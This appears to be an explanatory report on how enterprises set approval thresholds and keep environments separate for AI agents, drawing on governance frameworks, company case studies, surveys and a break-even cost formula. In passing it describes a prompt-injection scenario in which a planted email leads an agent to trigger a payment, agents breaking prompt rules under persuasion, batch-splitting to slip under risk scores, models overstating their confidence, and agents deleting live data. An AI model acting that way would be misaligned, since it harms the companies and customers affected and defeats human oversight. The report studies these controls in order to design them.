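# Approval thresholds and environment separation for AI agents in enterprises

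## Agents, sign-off limits and separate environments

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, with some choice over which tools to call and when. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and maintain databases. They limit what agents can do mainly through two controls, both much older than AI agents. An approval threshold is an amount of money or level of impact above which a person must sign off on the agent's action. Environment separation means keeping the systems where engineers build and test software apart from the live systems that serve customers, so that a mistake in one does not reach the other.

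### One agent, two tasks

An imaginary retailer has an agent that works for both its support desk and its engineers. A customer writes that a $640 dishwasher arrived with a dented door and asks for a refund. The host, the ordinary program that runs the model, gives it the message and a list of tools for looking up orders, sending email and issuing refunds. The model outputs a request for the order record, and the host fetches it. The model then outputs a short piece of structured text with the refund tool's name, the order number and the amount.

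No money has moved yet, because there is only text so far. The host then reads the text, attaches a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system) and sends the request to the payment system, which pays the refund. This request from an agent to another system is called a tool call. To prevent the refund, a check must run before the payment system carries out the call.

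Later an engineer asks the same agent to clear duplicate rows out of the customer table. The model writes a database command, and the host sends it with a credential, as it did with the refund. The address and credential that the host attaches determine whether the command runs on a practice copy or on the table the shop depends on. The command itself might be identical in both cases. A money limit is easy to apply to a refund, but a deletion has no amount attached, so somebody has to judge in advance how bad a wrong one would be.

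*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, and centers its analysis on the moment when an agent calls a tool. The analysis covers reading as well as writing, because an agent that may read a sensitive file and may also send email can leak the file without breaking either permission. The paper also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions.

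### Holding an action and refusing it

An approval gate is a point at which software holds an agent's action until a person accepts or rejects it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate as a set of rules that software applies in a fixed order. Deny rules first block dangerous actions, then allow rules let low-risk actions through, and any action that neither covers goes to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong.

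The retailer might allow refunds of up to $100 without approval, send those between $100 and $2,000 to a supervisor, and refuse anything larger. The approval threshold is then $100, and $2,000 is a hard limit, above which the software refuses the action and a supervisor can't approve it. The $640 dishwasher refund waits for the supervisor.

Because deny rules take priority, a carelessly broad allow rule cannot permit something that the company has already forbidden. An action that nobody foresaw goes to a person for approval, whereas a gate that allowed actions by default would let it through. This caution produces more approval requests and, with them, approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests mount up.

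A hard limit applies consistently, and no customer can talk the agent into exceeding it, but it also blocks the legitimate $2,400 refund, which an employee must then make by some other route. A gate holds the refund for a reviewer, who can look at the photograph of the damage and let it through. This works only if the reviewer actually checks the request and has enough information to judge it. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues object to the bare question "Allow this action?" They say a useful request shows the operation, the target system, the exact values, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. It also offers choices beyond yes and no, such as approving once or correcting the amount.

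A limit on each action doesn't cap the total. With a $100 approval threshold, an agent can issue fifty refunds of $90 without sign-off, which costs the retailer $4,500. A cumulative cap limits the total over a set period.

### Where sign-off limits come from

Companies have long written down who may commit how much of their money, usually in a document called a delegation of authority. *Limits of Authority* (2014), from the American pest-control and lawn-care company Massey Services, is close to the refund case because it covers the settlement of customers' claims. The company last reviewed it in March 2025.

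| Who may approve at Massey Services | Termite and pest claims | Lawn claims |
|---|---|---|
| General managers | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Technical directors and supervisors | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Risk manager, regional and division managers | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| Regional vice presidents | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| One senior executive, such as the chief financial officer | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Two specified senior executives together | $25,000 | $25,000 |
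| Chief executive | Above $25,000 | Above $25,000 |

A large claim moves up through the approval levels one at a time, and the appropriate people at each level must approve it before it goes further. The person at the top therefore receives a claim that several others have already examined. A gate that sends every large refund from an agent straight to one supervisor applies a threshold but omits these earlier reviews.

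Approval limits rarely depend on the amount alone. Carbon Revolution's *Authority Levels and Delegation Policy* (2021) allows the Australian wheel manufacturer's chief financial officer to approve a project of up to $150,000 if it is already in the budget, but only up to $50,000 if it is not. For contracts, the limits combine a sum with a length of time. ICANN's *Financial Control Procedures*, an archived policy of the body that coordinates internet domain names, also tied approval to the budget. It recommended that the chief executive be able to sign general contracts of $300,000 or less if they fell within the approved annual budget.

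Carbon Revolution's policy also contains rules against evading its approval limits. Staff may not split a transaction into smaller values to bring it under a lower limit, which is the human equivalent of the fifty refunds. Someone with delegated authority may not delegate it further, and a manager who delegates authority remains responsible for the resulting approvals. These rules apply fairly directly to agents, including the ban on further delegation, since one agent can hand part of its task to another.

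Separation of duties, the companion rule, means that the person who requests a payment should not approve it. In *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls for managers to divide the work of authorizing, processing and recording, and reviewing transactions and handling the assets, so that nobody controls every key part. GAO's *The Green Book* explains that federal executive agencies must base their internal controls on these standards, whose 2025 edition took effect with fiscal year 2026. At Carbon Revolution, employees cannot authorize purchase orders they raised, and managers cannot ask their subordinates to approve what the managers initiated.

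The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the same thinking to computer systems. According to its *Separation of Duties*, dividing roles lowers the risk that one person could do harm without an accomplice. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes a stricter form, dual authorization, in which two authorized people must both approve a privileged command before it runs. NIST cautions organizations to weigh the risk of the delay this causes where safety requires an immediate response.

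An approval gate separates requesting from approving, so the agent requests an action and a person decides whether to approve it. A company that let a second copy of the same model approve requests would still separate the two roles, but it would probably lose much of the benefit, because both copies may well make the same mistake.

Least privilege, the oldest computing idea here, means giving each user and program only the access the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included it among its design principles in 1975. NIST's *Least Privilege* extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an agent.

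Surapani and colleagues point out that the principle applies to agents at several levels. A company can limit which tools the agent has, which of them it may use at a given step, what values it may put into a call, how much data a call returns, and how much authority it may pass to another agent. The retailer could therefore let its agent refund only the order that the customer wrote about, up to the price of that order, instead of giving it a key to the whole payment account. Such limits are difficult to set because an agent chooses its own steps, and developers who do not know which tools it will need are tempted to give it all of them.

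### Separate environments

An environment is a set of servers, data and credentials that a company uses for one purpose. Engineers write and try out changes in development and use testing to check whether the changes work. Staging is a copy of the live set-up for final checks before release. Production holds live data and serves real users. Promotion means moving a change from development or staging into production.

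Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a standard for the US state's computer systems, says that separating development and testing from production, and restricting developers' access to production, reduces the risk of accidental or unauthorized changes to the live system. The accompanying policy, *Separation of Production and Development Environments*, forbids development and test work on production systems. Georgia accepts either physical separation, with different machines, or logical separation, where software keeps the environments apart.

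*Separate Test Environments*, from myctrl.tools, reproduces a NIST control that gives a usable test of whether environments are separate enough. Activity in the test environment must not affect the operational one, and operational information must not leak into the test environment by accident. For the retailer's agent, the first requirement means that clearing duplicates from the practice copy must not change the real customer table. The second means that real customers' details should not end up in the practice copy by oversight.

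In practice, keeping environments separate depends largely on credentials. If the development environment contains a password that works on the production database, an agent that finds the password can get into that database, even if the company's network diagram shows the two environments as separate. Changes still have to move into production before customers can use them, and this planned step, called promotion, is a natural place to require approval.

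An agent's blast radius is everything that its errors could damage, given its access. If the agent holds credentials only for the practice copy, a bad deletion can damage only that copy. Huang and Zhou recommend keeping the blast radius small with nested layers of containment, from a sandbox (a closed-off space in which a program runs) through limits on files and network access to caps on spending. They argue for containment because gates miss some things, such as actions that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination.

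They also give an example of one control reducing the need for the other. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, has a mode in which it works without stopping for approval, and they attribute this to the sandbox, which limits the damage it can do. This argument is based on design rather than measurement, and it holds only to the extent that the sandbox contains the agent. Restricting an agent's access also limits the work it can do.

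### What an agent changes

An agent can repeat a mistake much faster than a person can. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy may make a few bad refunds before a colleague notices. An agent with the same misunderstanding, making one call every two seconds, would issue 1,800 in an hour. Many older controls are built for the pace of human work. At Carbon Revolution, for example, the chief financial officer reviews the list of delegations once a quarter.

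An agent also often acts with the permissions of the person who started it, or through a company account with broad access. Those permissions suited a person who could recognize a suspicious request. Security researchers call this weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which each step is ordinary behavior for an agent. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment system receives a valid credential, correctly verifies the caller and pays, because nothing in the call shows that a stranger's email prompted it.

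The most important change is that an agent may treat a written rule as advice. Suppose the retailer's standing instructions to the agent include "never refund more than $100 without approval." The model receives this rule as text, along with the customer's message and the order record, and all of it affects the output. The model will usually comply, but a persuasive customer, a planted instruction or a long and confusing task may lead it to break the rule, and the refund call is then sent like any other.

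An enforced restriction does not depend on the model's compliance. The host sends each tool call to a policy engine, software outside the model that allows or denies the call according to written rules. If the model proposes a $640 refund and the limit is $100, the engine holds the refund for approval, whatever text led the model to propose it. This protection works only if every refund must pass through the engine and the rule is sensible, since an engine with a $10,000 threshold will allow a mistaken refund of $9,000.

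Surapani and colleagues consider instructions in the prompt useful as a first filter, since training models to give some instructions priority over others reduces how often the models propose unauthorized actions. They argue that this training cannot be the only filter, because compliance is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to examine. They add that training rewards a model for meeting a measurable proxy for what its designers want, and models sometimes meet the proxy in ways that defeat its purpose. Their reasoning seems sound, though it does not establish how often a prompt alone would fail in a given company.

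Human organizations have never relied on the written table alone either. At Carbon Revolution, finance staff compare signatures with specimens before payment, and whoever processes a payment must reasonably believe that the policy was followed. The policy engine does this kind of checking for an agent, at the agent's speed. It can detect that a refund exceeds the limit but not whether the dishwasher was really dented, so the supervisor still has to judge that.

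The case for the approval gate therefore depends on whether the person asked to approve actions stops the bad ones. Separate environments need a boundary that holds when the agent makes a mistake, and whether it does is a practical question because agents have deleted live company data.

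## How enterprises set thresholds: written rules and surveys

Each company has to decide in advance which of its agents' actions need approval, because a reviewer can only stop the actions that reach them. Governments and companies have published a good deal about the kinds of action that should need approval, but very few specific amounts above which an action should need it.

### Criteria for placing an action

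Money is the simplest criterion, because a request for a refund or a purchase already includes an amount. Many harmful actions don't involve a sum of money, so written rules are also based on whether the action is reversible, how many records or people it affects, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action reaches people outside the company.

Most published schemes consider whether an action can be reversed. One of the fullest treatments is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them after an error, with one that sends email to outsiders. It also treats a change as hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. If the retailer's agent places a mistaken order, the retailer can delete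 it from its own system, but the supplier may still expect payment.

The number of records matters because one tool call can change many at once. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes the agent tools in a commercial work-order system that rates a call affecting more than ten records as riskier than the same call on one.

Sensitive data raises the risk even when an agent only reads it. IMDA considers the risk even higher if the agent keeps memory between sessions, because it can then store what it has read.

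IMDA treats contact with outside systems as a factor in both the severity and the likelihood of an error. Errors are more severe when an agent sends data out, because it can leak that data, and more likely when it reads from the open web, because it can pick up planted instructions. Errors are also more likely when the task is complex, the agent is free to plan its own steps, or several agents work together.

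Delegations of authority for employees account for the likelihood of a bad decision mostly through seniority, on the assumption that a regional vice president makes fewer mistakes than a new manager. An agent has no seniority, so a company has to estimate its error rate from tests and past use.

### A worked approval table

The table below shows limits based on these criteria for a retailer with four agents. The figures are illustrative. A real company would need to calculate its own from the cost of a review and the loss it expects from errors.

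| Agent | Proceed | Proceed and notify | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Up to $40 | Above $40 and up to $100 | Above $100, or any refund to a different card (the software refuses anything above $2,000) |
| Purchasing | Up to $250, from an approved supplier and within budget | Above $250 and up to $1,000, from an approved supplier and within budget | Above $1,000, any new supplier, any unbudgeted purchase, or any contract longer than a year |
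| Email | Messages to staff, or a standard order update to one customer | A reply in the agent's own wording to one customer, or a standard message to between 2 and 20 customers | Any other message to outsiders, or any message with personal data attached |
| Deployment | Changes in development and testing | Promotion to staging | Promotion to production, or any deletion of live data |

An action belongs in the strictest column that matches any of its features. The $640 dishwasher refund needs approval because of its amount. A $90 order from a new supplier also needs approval, because a fraudulent supplier would probably start with an invoice too small for anyone to check.

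Notifying a supervisor doesn't stop the agent's action. A supervisor who learns that the agent wrongly refunded $80 may not get the money back, but can prevent the next bad refund. The middle column therefore suits actions that do little damage, or that someone can undo before the damage spreads.

The weakest entry there is probably the email in the agent's own wording, because nobody can recall it once a customer has read it. A more cautious retailer would require approval for those replies, but an employee would then have to read every one, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

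### Scoring an action that has no price

Pan and Hou's system calculates a risk level for each call. Developers first give every tool a base level, where low counts as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and critical as 3. When an agent calls the tool, the software adds one level for each of these conditions that applies:

- the call affects more than ten records
- it processes a batch of more than five items
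- it touches a different brand within the same company
- it overwrites published content
- nobody can undo it

The software subtracts one level if the call affects exactly one record, and another if the call stays within the caller's own store. The final level is the base plus these adjustments, but never below low or above critical. A call that ends at high or critical waits for approval, and any other call runs immediately.

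Creating a ticket (a request for work such as a repair) has a low base level. The following results come from applying the published factors to several cases, counting each new ticket as one affected record.

| Call | Calculation | Final level | Waits for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create one ticket in the caller's own store | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, raised to 0 | Low | No |
| Create 50 tickets across several stores of one brand | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | High | Yes |
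| Create 50 tickets, all in the caller's own store | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | Medium | No |
| Create the same 50 tickets across several stores, in ten batches of five | 0 for each batch | Low | No |
| Use a high-risk tool to make an irreversible change to one record in the caller's own store | 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 | Medium | No, by the formula alone |

Unlike a flat rule for ticket creation, the score lets single tickets through and holds the large batch. However, Pan and Hou call the batch of 50 medium risk, which fits their factors only if all the tickets are in the caller's own store, and in that case nobody would review the batch. The size conditions also give 5,000 tickets the same score as 50, and an agent that works in small batches avoids both conditions. Catching small batches that add up would require a cumulative cap.

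The last row of the table is more worrying because it could cover permanently deleting the only copy of one customer's contract. The two discounts would then cancel out most of the risk that the tool's developers had identified. Each tool also has a setting that can require approval, which 20 of the 85 tools use, but Pan and Hou do not make clear whether it overrides a lowered score. A company that copied the method would want the setting to override the score, or would drop the discounts for irreversible actions.

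Over four weeks, the system handled 1,247 calls that changed something, and Pan and Hou count 23 of them (1.84%) as unnecessary escalations. They also report that an average of 18.3% of such calls moved to a higher risk level. If that average applies to these calls, about 228 moved up, and roughly 10% of those escalations were unnecessary. That rate is higher than 1.84% but still tolerable. Neither percentage measures how many risky calls the score missed.

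IMDA's framework describes a simpler rule used by Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit files, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or fetch anything from the network. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. The fixed rule is easier to predict and explain than a score. But it also generates requests for harmless edits, so Tencent lets users loosen the defaults on low-risk projects to reduce alert fatigue.

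### Human checkpoints in public guidance

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In May, IMDA published a revised version that added company case studies and incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies. It updated the framework again in June.

IMDA asks organizations to define the points at which an agent needs a person's approval, and suggests four kinds:

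- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above an amount they set

Read literally, the second kind would send every refund and every customer email to a reviewer. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, because elsewhere it describes agents needing approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. It leaves the amount to the company. The third kind is hard to put in a table like the retailer's because the software first needs a record of the agent's normal behavior.

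Like Surapani and colleagues, IMDA wants reviewers to have choices beyond yes and no. It also says that requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that a company can require reviewers to give a written reason for high-risk actions. If no reviewer is available, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the software should block the action.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve without reading or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer should reject.

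National cyber agencies are more restrictive. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the five, the US civilian cyber agency CISA (2026), announced the paper's release on 1 May. The agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend human approval before high-impact actions such as system resets, outbound network traffic and deletion of critical records. A company that strictly followed the first recommendation would have few such actions to approve. The second seems to be for the many companies that will use agents for riskier tasks, and for agents that end up doing riskier work than anyone planned.

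The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise an agent that mistook a deletion for a routine action would also misjudge whether to ask about it. Requests to delete logs stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed them, because an investigator would need the logs after an error.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. The agents would probably need to run on different models to add much protection.

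Australia's ASD has since repeated the advice. In July, it called for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions" (ASD, 2026), and in August, after an incident with an agent, it told individuals to have a person review and approve what their agents do (ASD, 2026). For Australian government bodies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* accepts either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, which usually means a person who watches the agent and can step in but does not approve each action. The addendum also calls for a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

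Binding law is narrower than this guidance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The article sets no amounts and does not generally require people to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

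Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants in the EU, but not the retailer's refund agent. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

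### What named companies do

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests, has the clearest set of tiers in IMDA's case studies. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The third criterion is unusual, and it matters because an approval rule doesn't work if nobody has the time or knowledge to apply it.

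| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Repairs to failed connections between systems, corrections to data mappings | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

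Dayos treats every action in the first tier as reversible and says that errors there cause no lasting damage. This seems too confident about passwords and access. An administrator can cancel a password reset that went to an impostor, but the impostor will still know whatever they read before then. The case study also does not define the difference between an "access request" in the first tier and a "permission modification" in the third, so two companies could copy these tiers and put the same request in different ones.

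Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, comes closest to publishing a monetary limit. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, which the company does not publish. Dedicated hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The cap would stop the agent from paying everyone twice if the margin is reasonably small, but it could miss a payment to the wrong employee.

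Other companies assign particular stages of the work to people. At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and staff check the figures and make the decisions. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. In both cases the agent only advises, so no threshold is necessary. The risk is that the person approves the agent's work without reviewing it.

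Stability Solutions, which builds data-verification systems, has an agent that answers questions from the public. Employees vet each message before the agent receives it, so they can catch planted instructions. This takes staff time for every message, and Stability expects to drop the practice as the agent becomes more reliable.

The drug maker MSD sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick internal review, and those at the higher levels go through a technical review, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and plans to have it working before allowing the higher levels of autonomy. Approving an agent once takes less work than approving each of its actions, but an approved agent can still take a bad action.

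The companies supplied these accounts themselves for a government publication that presents good practice. None of the accounts gives a dollar threshold for an individual action or reports how often reviewers rejected an action. They are good evidence that several firms have thought about where to require approvals, but they do not show whether the approvals work.

### Written rules on separate environments

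The rules on separating environments are older and firmer than the rules on approval, and the main ones do not mention agents at all.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard against which companies certify how they manage information security. Control 8.31 in Annex A of its 2022 edition calls for companies to separate and secure their development, testing and production environments. A company may leave out an Annex A control if it can justify the omission, so a certificate alone does not prove that the company separates its environments.

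Businesses that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Requirement 6.5.3 of version 4.0.1 (2024) is more specific than the ISO control: companies must separate production from all pre-production environments and enforce the separation with access controls. On a plain reading, a company would fail this requirement if one credential gave its coding agent access to both. Requirement 6.5.5 bars live card numbers from pre-production environments unless the company protects those environments to the same standard as production.

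The NIST control on separate test environments, CM-4(1) in the SP 800-53 catalogue, also governs changes. Before a change goes into the operational system, an organization must analyze it in a separate test environment for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibilities and deliberate harm. NIST includes this control only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so federal agencies need not adopt it by default for less critical ones. The control would apply to code that an agent writes, but not to a live command that the agent types straight into a production database.

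Newer guidance applies the same ideas to agents. ASD and its partners recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before production and keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an attacker breaks into a scheduling component of a customer support system. Because the company has separated its agents poorly, the attacker reaches the neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

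IMDA notes that a test environment should resemble production as closely as possible, or the results will mean little, but that a very realistic one may give an untested agent tools that affect the real world. The retailer could test its refund agent safely with a fake payment system, but that system may not reproduce the delays and error messages that confuse the agent. If the agent were connected to the real payment system, it could pay out money during a test.

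GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used separation to reduce the need for approval. It first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems, and did not let the agents connect to external tools. It later allowed users to run the agents in sandboxes built into their operating systems, where the agents can carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. GovTech said it did this to reduce the mental load on the people approving actions. Dayos's third tier requires no approvals because it keeps the agent away from production entirely.

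### What surveys report

Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed 518 US directors, vice presidents and top executives about how much their companies review AI work. The research firm Centiment ran the survey in the first week of July 2026, and Gillespie (2026) reports the results in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*.

In all, 85% of companies reported some human approval or oversight of work done with AI. That includes 26% where people approve every action they can feasibly review, 29% where they approve most actions, and 30% where they step in only for high-stakes actions. The remaining 15% let AI run without human approval.

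In the same survey, companies most often based their approval requirements on regulation (66%), followed by whether someone can undo the action (52%). Thresholds were set "by dollar value or business impact" at 49% of companies, but that answer combines two of the main criteria, so the share with an actual dollar threshold could be much smaller. Rules differ between departments at 62% of the companies.

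Seventy-nine percent of executives would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, and 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000 on the same terms. At least for small sums, the second figure contradicts Gillespie's conclusion that most executives want a person involved once the budget is at stake.

Thirty-eight percent said their company had suffered harm from using AI without human review, most often time spent correcting its work. In that group, 49% thought their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% at companies without such problems. Gillespie suggests either that heavy review causes failures or that companies that watch closely notice more errors. Companies may also have tightened their rules after something went wrong, and executives now resent the extra work. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is correct.

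Gillespie also claims that companies reviewing everything get no better output than those reviewing only high-stakes work. The article shows no support for this, since it doesn't report results for the two groups separately. The claim suits Zapier, whose product pauses a workflow for approval only where the customer has asked for it.

Every respondent worked at a company with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy, so the share with human oversight may well be lower among companies in general. The percentages also aren't specific to agents, because the questions covered all AI-powered work.

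Executives' survey answers describe company policy, which may differ from what the software does. Zapier also reported, in the headline of a companion article, that 79% of executives say employees work around their AI governance policies.

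## Where the threshold should lie: the cost of review against the expected loss

A company can make a first estimate of its approval threshold from the cost of a review, the agent's error rate, the share of the money it could never recover, and the share of errors that reviewers catch. The calculation is easy, but believable inputs are harder to find, and the threshold changes if reviewers catch fewer errors as requests pile up.

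### The break-even amount

Let c be the cost of one review, p the chance that the agent's action is wrong, s the share of the action's value that the company would lose for good, and d the chance that the reviewer catches the error. If the action is worth V, leaving it unreviewed loses p × s × V on average. A review prevents a fraction d of that loss, so it saves p × s × d × V. Review pays when this saving is more than c, that is, when V is above

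**c / (p × s × d)**

Suppose a supervisor at the retailer spends $5 worth of time reviewing each refund and catches 80% of the errors. If 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the retailer recovers only half of the money it wrongly pays out, the threshold is $5 / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8), or $1,250.

On these figures, the $640 dishwasher refund should go through without review, because checking it would cost $5 and save $2.56 on average. A threshold of $100, like the one in the retailer's approval table, would make sense only if at least 12.5% of refunds were wrong. But the result is sensitive to the inputs. If the agent's error rate were 2% instead of 1%, the threshold would fall to $625 and the dishwasher refund would go to the supervisor.

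### A weak reviewer and the hard limit

One experiment measured a catch rate of only 13.6%. With that value for d, the retailer's threshold rises from $1,250 to about $7,350.

A $7,000 refund still loses $35 on average if nobody reviews it. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would save $4.76 of that, but the review costs $5, so it isn't worth buying. That doesn't make the refund safe, since an expected loss of $30.24 would remain even with review.

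The retailer can also refuse the refund. Suppose a refusal costs $25, because an employee then has to investigate the claim from the start and pay it by hand, and suppose for simplicity that this employee makes no mistakes. Refusing is better than paying unreviewed once the expected loss passes $25, at a refund of $5,000. The cheapest policy then depends on the reviewer:

| Cheapest choice | Reviewer catches 80% of errors | Reviewer catches 13.6% of errors |
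|---|---|---|
| Pay without review | Up to $1,250 | Up to $5,000 |
| Send to the reviewer | $1,250 to $20,000 | Never |
| Refuse | Above $20,000 | Above $5,000 |

With the weak reviewer, an approval gate is not the best option at any amount. In general, a gate is the best option for some amounts only if the catch rate is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a refusal, which here is $5 / $25, or 20%. A company with poor reviewers should therefore lower its hard limit, even though the formula gives a higher approval threshold. The exact limit of $5,000 is less certain, since the employee who investigates a refused claim will sometimes make mistakes too.

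### Finding the error rate and the catch rate

The retailer can get c from its staff's time records and s from its payment records. It can estimate p by auditing a random sample of past refunds.

An enterprise could instead ask the agent how sure it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent minimizes cost by passing a decision to a person whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of labor cost to error cost, which is the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer. For the dishwasher, where a review costs $5 and an error costs $320, the agent should ask for help if it is less than 98.4% likely to be right.

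The proof requires the agent to have an accurate estimate of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or flag a comment as toxic, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Several of these models are small, and newer ones may produce better estimates. But the dishwasher decision depends on the difference between 98% and 99%, so even a slight bias would make it unreliable.

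With training, one small model learned to make the cost-minimizing choice almost every time when the prompt stated the prediction's accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. The company therefore still has to measure p to give the model a reliable figure.

Companies probably know less about the catch rate than about any other input. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them. The corresponding catch rates, 60% and 33%, would put the retailer's threshold at about $1,700 and $3,000.

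Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes a strict standard of evidence for d. The company plants unsafe requests in the live queue, counts how many the reviewers stop, and uses the lower confidence bound of that rate as d. Suppose reviewers stop 16 of 20 planted refunds. The observed rate is 80%, but the lower 95% confidence bound is about 60%, so the retailer should use a threshold near $1,670 until it has tested more. A lower d also means counting more of the loss as uncontrolled, which strengthens the case for a hard limit.

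### Costs and losses outside the formula

The formula omits the cost of delay, but the retailer can add it to c. If making an honest customer wait costs $3 in goodwill, the threshold rises from $1,250 to $2,000. This works only while the wait is short and steady. If requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the queue grows every day and no fixed allowance for delay is enough.

Reviewers also reject good actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how approval requests describe an agent's action, gives some idea of how often, although its approvers were language models. They refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, or about 2% after setting aside a flaw in the test material. If each wrongly refused refund costs the retailer $50, a 2% rate adds about $1 to the cost of every review and raises the threshold to roughly $1,500. A 16% rate would raise it to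 about $3,230.

For some actions, such as deleting the customer table, the price doesn't indicate how much the company could lose. A $30 refund to a different card may be the first sign that someone has taken over a customer's account. Here the company can replace s × V with an estimate of the whole unrecoverable loss. If rebuilding the customer table would cost $200,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a $5 review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 1 in 32,000.

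Nobody can show from ordinary experience that an agent is that reliable. Ten thousand deletions without an error would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 1 in 3,300. An average also hides how bad the worst case is. If one error bankrupts a company, the savings on the other 31,999 deletions don't make up for it. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) sets a separate ceiling on impact, above which software may not act alone, however confident it is. Sarker tests the framework only on synthetic data, but the ceiling is sensible and easy to enforce.

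Manipulation is a deeper problem for the formula because it makes p depend on the threshold. Once dishonest customers learn that refunds below $1,250 go through, they will ask for $1,200. If 5% of the refunds just under the threshold became fraudulent, review would be worth its cost from $250 upward. But if the retailer lowered the threshold to $250, the fraud would move below $250. Customers can also stay under the threshold by splitting a large claim into small ones.

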